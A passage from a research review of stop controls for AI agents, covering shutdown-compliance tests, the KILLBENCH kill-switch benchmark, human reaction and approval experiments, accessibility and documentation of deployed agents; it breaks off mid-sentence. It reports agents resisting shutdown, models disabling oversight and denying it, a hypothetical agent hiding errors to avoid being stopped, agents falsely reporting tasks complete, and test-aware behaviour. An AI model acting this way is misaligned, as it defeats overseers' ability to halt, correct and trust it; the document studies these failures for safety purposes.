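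Excessive obedience is also dangerous outside benchmarks. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Some researchers want to exploit this readiness to obey. If someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner cannot revoke the agent's credentials or reach its server, but can put text on the page that the agent will read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for external kill switches of this kind. It runs 550 malicious tasks, in eight scenarios on seven websites, on four agent set-ups. A kill switch counts as successful only if the agent halts while running.

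KILLBENCH also includes 250 legitimate tasks, because text that halts an attacker may also halt a customer's shopping agent. Its "cost per kill" divides the drop in success rate on legitimate tasks by the share of malicious agents halted. If a warning halts 80% of malicious agents but cuts legitimate success from 90% to 82%, the cost per kill is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. A website owner would want this figure close to zero. Even a warning that achieved this would probably not stop an attacker who chose a model that ignores planted requests, as Qwen did in all 32 cases. The method is therefore better suited to stopping careless attackers than determined ones.

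### What staged tests can show about deployed systems

A staged test can prove that a behaviour is possible, but estimating how common it is requires a realistic sample. The maths-problem and blackmail studies were staged tests. Biyani and colleagues came closest to a realistic sample, but they tested only software work. No one has measured how often deployed agents resist being stopped, though resistance seems to be rare in recorded incidents.

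Newer models appear to comply more. GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in most of Schlatter's trials without a shutdown instruction, whereas their successors, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6, failed to stop in at most 0.4% of trials with a signature available and at most 7.3% without one. The tests differ too much to attribute the improvement to the models alone. In the Stuttgart study, the rate varied more than fourfold with the circumstances, across the same set of models. Developers have released further models since the October test, which would need their own tests.

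Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 or more for the bug-fixing and command-line transcripts. They averaged 0.79 for the developer conversations, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The low failure rate in the developer conversations is therefore harder to attribute to the tested model recognizing a test, although the estimates don't prove what it recognized. The effect is also not always large. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its scenario was real, it took the risky action in 21.25% of cases, compared with 18.75% when they told it that the scenario was a simulation.

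Four of the seven models never failed in the developer conversations, in 3,000 trials each. If those trials were independent, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. It could be higher, because the trials came from only 50 recorded sessions. At 0.1%, a company that sent its agents 200 stop requests a day would see one ignored about every five days. That rate is good enough for a first attempt at stopping an agent, as long as the company can also revoke the agent's access.

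*ShutdownMod* does not test for agents that prevent a stop request from being made. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. Such behavior is plausible, since Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it when questioned. For example, an invoice agent could leave its mistaken payments out of the daily summary, giving its owner no reason to stop it, and still pass all 63,000 trials.

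## What experiments show about people at the stop control

Even if an agent obeys every stop request, a person still has to notice the problem and send one. Researchers were timing people on this kind of task by the 1980s, when technicians had to stand close to a moving robot arm to program it. Experiments on people supervising software agents are much newer.

### How far a robot arm travels

Technicians taught a robot its movements with a pendant, a hand-held control box. In a Japanese experiment from 1984, people pressed a pendant button that should have raised the arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. On average they took 0.53 seconds to stop it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, explain how this result supports Japan's recommended limit of 14 cm a second. Two standard deviations above the average, which allows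 for slow responders, is 1.42 seconds. In that time the arm travels

14 cm per second × 1.42 seconds ≈ 20 cm

A technician's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, so the arm would stop just short of it. But the calculation does not include the arm's braking distance. At 25 cm a second, the limit in the American standard, the arm would travel about 35 cm. Helander and colleagues call that limit "clearly arbitrary".

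According to a fuller report of the Japanese experiment, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), the eleven participants stopped the arm by releasing the button they were already holding. The shorter paper describes them pressing a stop button. Letting go is probably quicker than moving a hand to another button, so 0.53 seconds may be too short an estimate for a separate emergency stop.

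Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which nine men hit an emergency button whenever the arm overshot its target. They reacted in about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm a second and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm a second, because the faster movement was easier to see. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm. The men had practised and knew that overshoots were coming.

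People react later when they have other work to do. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested five students and four industrial workers who monitored a robot while doing another task. The robot's arm travelled further before they responded if the other task was demanding, the light was dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm a second for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the operator lets go. An office worker who answers email while an AI agent runs in another window is also doing a demanding task and has a poor view of the agent.

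### Button size, placement and guards

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studied stop buttons on teach pendants, the handheld controllers used to program robots. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), twelve men each pressed a stop button 60 times, across ten positions and two sizes. They pressed the one-inch button more than 7% faster than the half-inch one, and were fastest when the button was on the front of the pendant, beside the other controls.

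The gains were small in absolute terms. The best combination took 0.110 seconds and the worst 0.169, a difference of less than 1 cm of travel at 14 cm a second. Timing started only when the participant's hand left its resting place, so these figures exclude the time taken to notice the fault. As with the agent deleting five files a second, helping people notice the fault sooner would save more time than making the switch faster.

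A guard around a stop button prevents accidental presses, but people take longer to press a guarded button and miss it more often. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), guidance on the EU's machinery rules, allows manufacturers to fit a protective collar only if it does not impair access to the button. A full collar is unacceptable in principle, although a manufacturer could show by testing that a particular one is suitable. A software confirmation box similarly prevents accidental halts but delays deliberate ones.

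False stops also affect people's willingness to press the button at all. Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a real signal from noise. In their model, the more a false stop costs, the surer a worker must be that a stop is needed before pressing the button. Workers under pressure to "keep the line moving" may set this threshold too high. Managers can lower it through instructions and feedback, which costs less than redesigning the robot. The pilot experiment measured only reaction times, so it did not test this part of the model.

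### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A software agent's mistakes are often harder to see than a robot arm in the wrong place. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one dark pattern. Each participant did eight tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. They could pause a recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording play, or object by skipping it.

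With supervision, people avoided the dark pattern more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, but its table shows ten. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-selected settings that assumed consent, but fell from 40% to 25% for a registration form that only appeared compulsory. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

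Some of the improvement probably came from the agent, Operator, which avoided the dark pattern by itself in eleven tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks had the lowest avoidance rates, both when people supervised Operator and when they worked alone. Operator paused at the right moments, but this left people with the decisions they were least able to make.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and thirteen said they had to guess the agent's reasons. They still avoided many dark patterns because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is encouraging for stop controls because it means a user can stop an agent in time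 without working out what is wrong.

### Permission rules that users write

Some products let users set rules for an agent in advance, because users can't watch it all day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis plan were recorded before the main data collection. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

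One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
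|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than people who decided every time, by 20 percentage points. The gap between the rules group and the model group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rules group without randomly assigning them. In the original randomised sample, the rules group still did worse, by 25 points, but it had only 16 members.

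The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the assistant still brought those decisions to them. They approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided every time. Participants in the rules group had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. No action in the private information category was necessary, so "never" would have been the right rule for it, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

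Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so it is unclear why the rules group approved more. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set some rules. An "excessive" action also isn't necessarily harmful. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it, and they may have been glad of the help. That explanation is less plausible for actions that participants had earlier said the assistant should never take, yet they approved 24 of the 56 requests to take such actions.

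The rules also saved less effort than the number of prompts suggests. Including setup, they saved an average of about 13 seconds compared with deciding every time, and the true difference could be zero. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly high control, so a company will learn little about how much control its users have by surveying them about how much they feel.

### What the prompt shows

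Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the permission prompt leaves out the relevant facts. Suppose the user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason in the prompt to refuse.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

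| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

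More information clearly reduced unsafe approvals. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement reduced them further than the full log did, because the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays.

The better prompts also take more time and effort. At the median times, 18 decisions a day would take about five minutes with the short description and ten with the consequence statement. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated the workload at 27 points with the short description and 43 with the consequence statement. That effort is reasonable for a bank transfer but not for every calendar entry, so a company would need to reserve the consequence statement for actions that are hard to reverse.

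Clearer displays can also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study of computer-use agents, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who programmed with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. A reminder to be careful would probably do little for people who already believe they are. An independent test that exposes the hidden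 fault looks more promising.

### A model of the tired reviewer

If people miss problems, a company may be tempted to send them more actions to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to argue that this can backfire. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

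reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. Sending a harmless action for review therefore uses up attention that a later, dangerous one may need. Dangerous actions get through if the guard sends too few actions for review, because the guard itself allows them, and also if it sends too many, because the reviewer then approves them.

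In the simulation, the best policy for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was to send 64% of actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Sending every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% for sending every action.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

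The only measured part of the model is the guard's performance. A language model scored 125 deliberately difficult actions, and Turan compared the scores with his own labels. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send nearly every safe one for review too. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows from that assumption. The curve also doesn't account for rest. If reviewers tired more slowly or recovered during breaks, the best policy would be closer to reviewing everything. The three "reviewers" used to test how far people agree about risk were also AI personas.

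Evidence from practice fits the general idea that people check requests less carefully as they get used to them, but it doesn't establish a particular curve for the decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers said they click through familiar prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), human reviewers of agent-written code approved more over time and commented 28% less. Some of this reduced scrutiny may be justified trust in agents that had done well.

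The model probably overstates how well fresh reviewers perform, as Turan acknowledges. Yan's participants approved 40% of the excessive actions within 18 prompts, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between 24% and 55% of the unsafe ones within 12. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have caught all of these actions. Showing fewer prompts will not correct errors that people make from the start, so a company also needs better prompts and firm limits on what the agent can do.

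### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can affect experts as well as tired or inexperienced users. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Across 560 AI-assisted assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and led them to abandon a correct judgement in the other 38.

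Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among the relevant cases, in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Small inconveniences can strengthen people's bias towards accepting an AI system's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If approving a decision takes one click but overriding it requires a written explanation, employees will probably override fewer decisions, including wrong ones.

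Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the EU's duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and depends partly on conditions there. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot give a hospital's staff more time. Regulators would also struggle to prove bias, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable for the bias.

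### Rare emergencies in short experiments

Laboratory participants meet far more emergencies than real overseers do. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and Collins told his participants that the robot was prone to malfunctions. People are more likely to look for problems when they expect them. If one request in 1,000 were harmful in ordinary use and an agent made 18 requests a day, its user would see a harmful one about every eight weeks, by which time approving would have become a habit. A researcher would need roughly 5,600 days of use to observe 100 such decisions.

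The effect of stakes is less predictable. Participants in a simulation lose nothing by approving a bad purchase, so they may be more careful when spending their own money. They also lose nothing by stopping, whereas a real worker may have to explain a missed deadline. Helander and Karwan had a similar worry about robot experiments on students. In one, participants judged a three-second pause long enough to pick up a part from under the robot's arm, which the experimenter considered unsafe in real life. Helander and Karwan suspected that the laboratory setting had encouraged this answer, and proposed observing robot operators unobtrusively at work.

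Most of the agent experiments also use a prompt to tell participants when to decide. They therefore measure how well people respond to a prompt, but someone whose agent is deleting the wrong files may not get one. The riders who passed Steven McCluskey on the escalator at Davis station had no prompt either.

Short experiments are still a good way to compare designs, because all participants work under the same artificial conditions. If a short description leads to more unsafe approvals than a full log when people are alert, it is unlikely to be safer when they are bored. The absolute rates transfer much less well to real work. A company that wants to measure its own rates could insert harmless test faults into its agents' ordinary work at unpredictable times, then record how many its staff notice and how long they take to halt the agent.

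## Whether disabled users, passengers and bystanders can reach the control

Someone who cannot see an approval prompt, or cannot move a mouse to it, has less control than these experiments suggest. A stop or opt-out control is accessible if people can perceive, reach and operate it in time without sight, hearing, fine hand movement, fluent reading or an account. A beep does not warn a deaf user that an agent has gone wrong, and someone with a tremor may be unable to press a small "stop" icon. A passer-by may see the danger but be unable to stop the system because they have no login.

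### The EU's accessibility clause

Article 16(l) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two older directives. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act of 2019, which has applied since June 2025, covers certain consumer products and services, such as smartphones, ticket machines, online shops and consumer banking.

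It is unclear how far the clause extends these requirements. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its guide *EU AI Act*, takes the narrow view that they apply only to high-risk systems already covered by the two directives. *Recital 80* of the EU AI Act suggests a wider view, calling for "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies". But a recital can only guide the interpretation of a duty, so a company can reasonably argue for the narrow view.

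Suppose a blind loan officer oversees a bank's credit-scoring system. The bank's customer app must be accessible because the European Accessibility Act covers consumer banking. Her control panel, which contains the stop button, is internal software and probably isn't covered if the law is read narrowly. Employment law requires the bank to provide reasonable accommodation, but the bank may be unable to change a panel that another company designed.

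The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in 2026, leaves Article 16 of the AI Act unchanged. But it lets the Commission limit other duties, including the stop-button duty in Article 14, for AI in some regulated products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Neither article applies directly to cars, which are on a separate list of products, so the Act gives a blind passenger in a driverless taxi no right to an accessible stop button.

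### What the web standard requires

Hogan Lovells advises companies to test against the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for accessible websites. California's privacy regulations also name WCAG as a standard for online notices, including the one containing the opt-out link.

Under WCAG, if a page sets a time limit, users must be able to switch it off, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or extend it after a warning. The warning must leave them at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. If an agent announces that it will send an email in ten seconds unless the user cancels, a blind user may still be listening to the announcement when the time runs out. The rule would normally entitle her to more time. But WCAG does not require the agent to wait before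 sending, and the rule does not apply if the agent sends the email at once.

Under the rule on moving content, users must be able to pause, stop or hide anything that starts moving by itself, continues for more than five seconds and appears beside other content. A similar rule covers information that updates itself. Both rules apply only to what is displayed. Some agents show a live picture of the browser they are using, and a button that froze the picture while the agent carried on shopping could satisfy these rules. A user who mistook it for a stop button would be worse off than with no button.

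WCAG also requires every function to work from a keyboard, but it doesn't limit the number of keystrokes, so a stop button that takes forty presses of the Tab key to reach can pass. Its rule on reading level belongs to the strictest of its three tiers, which laws rarely impose. A stop button can therefore meet the standard that regulators are likely to check and still be too slow or confusing to use in an emergency.

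### Blind users and an agent that pauses

Agents can be very useful to blind people, so it would be poor advice to tell them to avoid agents until the controls improve. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. In follow-up interviews, they completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, the software that reads an interface aloud. They were also about five times faster with the agent.

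A stop button is little help to users who can't tell when the agent has gone wrong, and the participants often couldn't. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, it had made a choice that the user had not specified, such as picking one of several equally cheap drinks. When the researchers went through examples of such choices with the participants, in 95% of cases the participants had not known there was more than one option.

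Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. Before each step, it generates questions about whether the instruction is ambiguous and answers them from what is on the page. If it finds an ambiguity, it gathers enough detail for an informed choice, then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. Distinct sounds mark clicks, typing, requests for input and completed actions.

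Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with TaxyAI, the agent Morae is based on. They attempted nine tasks with each.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of results, rated out of 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Time per task | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

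Most of the extra time came from the choices themselves, and all ten participants preferred Morae. Operator showed its work as images streamed from a remote browser, which the participants' screen readers could not read, so they had to rely on its own account of what it had done.

Morae's pauses do not replace a stop control, because the agent controls when they happen. In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, compared with 59% for Operator. About 40% of the pauses it made were wrong or premature. One participant wanted to hear how confident the agent was, to help decide when to interrupt. That seems sensible, since it would help when the agent fails to pause.

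### Getting to the button

A blind user who knows something is wrong may still need longer to act. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday computer tasks. Sighted participants took 92 seconds per task on average and completed 99% of them. Blind and low-vision participants took 211 seconds on average and completed 85%. They did not use a mouse, and about 72% of their keystrokes were for moving around the interface.

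These participants made about 0.85 actions a second, partly because they waited for the screen reader to finish speaking. If a stop button is 20 keystrokes away, reaching it at that pace takes

20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 24 seconds

The agent in the earlier example, which deletes five files a second, would delete almost 120 files in that time. A keyboard shortcut that works from any window would save nearly all of them. A sighted user with a hand on the mouse may be one click away from the same button.

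This is only an illustration, because the study did not measure how long people take to stop an agent. The closest task was closing a frozen web browser, one of 12 system tasks, which took blind and low-vision participants 114 seconds on average and sighted participants 52. The measured gap may also be a little too wide, because the blind and low-vision participants worked remotely on the researchers' laptops, where some of their personal shortcuts did not work.

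The researchers also gave the tasks to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 78.3% with a mouse and keyboard, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% when it could see only a magnified part of the screen. Newer models would probably do better. But the result helps explain why a blind user finds it hard to take over from an agent halfway through a task, since the agent works best by pointing and clicking, which she doesn't do.

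### Agents that do not know when to finish

In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used a GPT-5 agent on their own computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. The agent announced each action aloud. It completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%.

In 76 of those 431 cases, the agent failed to recognize whether it had finished, and either stopped too early or carried on. When asked for a new spreadsheet page, for example, it created one and then kept creating more. The 76 cases are about 6% of all commands, so someone who gave ten commands a day would see such a failure roughly every other day. Only some of these failures called for a stop control. An unwanted spreadsheet page is easy to delete, but the same loop in an online shop would be more expensive.

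Participants wanted to be able to approve, change or stop an action before it took effect, especially if it would be hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some opted out of using the agent for banking or anything involving passwords.

An agent running in the background needs a way to alert its user. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a small window that turns from green through yellow and orange to red as an agent's errors accumulate. After more than eight errors in a row, the window turns red and the system pauses the agent. The 30 participants managed the agent alongside other work better with Sidekick than with text updates alone. The paper does not describe the participants as disabled. The warning is visual while the agent is in the background, and speech comes only when the user returns to it. A blind user would benefit from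 the automatic pause but might not learn of it for some time. Adding a sound like Morae's would be an easy improvement.

No published study appears to have timed disabled people stopping an AI agent. Research on disabled people's use of agents is mostly about blind and low-vision users, so there is very little evidence on whether deaf people or people with motor or cognitive impairments can use these controls.

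### Passengers and emergency crews

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, concludes that users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to instruct it. In one case police entered an apartment, and in others the user turned to a second device or an administrator. Outside help is harder to get for a passenger in a moving car.

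Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, lets passengers ask the car to pull over through its phone app or a screen in the car. They can also call support staff. A blind passenger can operate the app with her phone's screen reader. The car looks for a safe place to stop rather than braking on the spot, which is the right default in traffic. But a blind passenger also needs to know where the car has stopped and which door is safe to open.

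California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, requires operators to have a passenger safety plan that explains how passengers can contact the company during a ride. The plan's measures must be accessible to people with disabilities, but the operator chooses their design. No published study appears to have measured how quickly blind passengers can stop a driverless car, or examined what they do when they can't easily reach their phone.

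California's rules are more specific about police and firefighters. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began in July 2026, requires manufacturers to keep a dedicated emergency telephone line. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets emergency officials nearby speak to a remote human operator. When officials send a message marking out an area, the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

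Two minutes is quick enough to keep most traffic away from a large fire but too slow to stop a car that is about to drive over a fire hose, since a car at 25 miles an hour covers about 1.3 km in that time. To stop the car, the firefighter depends on the voice device and on a remote operator who answers promptly and understands the situation. An ordinary bystander has no such way to reach the company, much like the child without an account in Perez's overheating kitchen.

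### Reaching a control and using it

In February 2026, an escalator trapped Steven McCluskey at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Its stop button had almost everything these other controls lack. The button was marked, required no account and was available to anyone, yet riders passed it for more than twenty minutes.

The bystanders were using the staircase alongside. Perez adds that two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Those two had noticed that something was wrong, but they may not have seen the button, may not have connected it with the man on the ground, or may have worried about getting into trouble. A larger sign would help people who miss the button, but people who are afraid of being blamed need to know in advance that they are allowed to press it.

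Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. This is evidence against indifference as an explanation. But people don't have to find a button to step between two people in a fight, and the footage doesn't show how often bystanders stop machines. No experiment appears to have tested whether passers-by would stop a malfunctioning delivery robot or driverless car, or whether they would know how.

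If a control is available to everyone, some people may use it without good reason. A large public button is therefore easiest to justify where halting is nearly always safe, as with a delivery robot moving at walking pace. On a car in fast traffic, a button that calls a remote operator would make more sense than one that applies the brakes.

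## How the stop controls of deployed agents are documented and used

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an AI agent has a stop control. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out for 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers the products as of 31 December 2025. Evidence on how often people use such controls is scarcer and comes mainly from one company, Anthropic.

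### Choosing and coding the 30 agents

AI research tools suggested 95 candidates, which the researchers then screened. An agent qualified only if it could plan, choose its own tools and change things on a computer with little supervision. It also had to be publicly available, handle general tasks and require no programming skills from its users. Finally, it had to attract heavy public interest or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The researchers selected 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 business products, mostly platforms on which companies build their own agents.

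Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including one on emergency stops. They relied on public documents and demos, and opened accounts where they could, but ran no tests. An entry can therefore show that a company describes a stop control, but not that the control halts the agent.

### What the Index records about stopping

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They name four that lack one: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and the automation platform n8n. They do not explain the other six, so their findings do not show that a third of the agents cannot be stopped.

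Some documented controls are crude. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw an agent from service. A company with a faulty invoice agent might have to halt its customer-service agent too. In five of the 30 products, including Perplexity's browser agent Comet, users cannot easily intervene until the agent has finished its task.

People also need to see what an agent is doing. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. For many business platforms, it is unclear whether a customer can monitor an individual run. Six of these platforms can start an agent in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and run it without human involvement. IBM's and n8n's products are among the six, and neither has a documented stop, which is more worrying than it would be for an assistant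 that waits for a user's next message.

### Undocumented is not the same as absent

The AI Agent Index uses "None found" where its researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. Some entries fit neither label. The *watsonx Orchestrate* entry reads "Doesn't seem to be an option to stop agent after it starts running", which is an inference. The entry for OpenAI's *Agent Builder* states that the user can stop the agent at any time, but gives no source.

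n8n does have a stop button. In a post on the company's forum, *I cancelled a webhook by mistake because of the design*, a user describes pressing it by accident. The user was about to open a finished run in a list when a new run appeared in the same place, with its stop button under the cursor. The post concerns an ordinary automated workflow, but n8n's agents are also built from workflows.

The button may not work in an emergency. In *Stop execution from terminal*, another user, illusionandcards, described a workflow that took up all of the computer's processing power, so n8n's interface would not open. Deactivating the workflow from the command line did not end the current run, and someone confirmed in a reply that no command could stop a single run. Restarting the software would have made other workflows fail. In a third thread, *Cancel Running Workflow Execution via n8n API*, a user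 complains that the official API has no stop function either, so a monitoring program could not use it to halt a run. n8n may have fixed these problems since, but a simple "yes" in the Index would have been as misleading as "none found", because the button was unavailable when the user needed it.

The evidence on HubSpot agrees more closely with the Index. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security company Adversa AI, also describes the agents as having no way to stop an individual run. It is unclear whether Adversa tested this or relied on the same public documents as the Index.

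### Missing safety information and later changes

The Index's best-known figure is that 135 of 240 safety fields, or 56%, have no public information. The fields cover eight topics, such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents, for each of the 30 agents. Business products have the most gaps, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat assistants at 44%. An empty field for known incidents may mean only that no incidents are known. Emergency stops are not one of the eight topics, so the figure does not measure how many agents lack a stop control.

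Twenty-five of the 30 agents have no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no information on outside testing. A customer who reads that an agent has a stop button will therefore rarely find evidence that anyone has tested the button.

Developers' replies have done little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350. The revised count is 227. The version that Staufer and colleagues presented at a conference in June still lists 20 agents with a documented stop and four without.

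The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page offers a correction form, but the project does not appear to have published a later edition, although the products have since changed. OpenAI's *Node reference* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder. IBM's *Now GA* announces a dashboard for monitoring watsonx agents while they run, and Fortune (2026) describes a ServiceNow control centre that receives a continuous log of its new desktop agents' actions. Better monitoring would help operators notice problems, but they would still need a way to halt the run.

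### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or edits a file, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

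Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

The two rates can rise together because approving and interrupting are alternative ways of supervising. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs and so seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run freely has to step in when something goes wrong.

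But the averages do not show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose that 40% of experienced users' turns run on auto-approval. If users interrupt 15% of those turns and 5% of the others, the overall rate is

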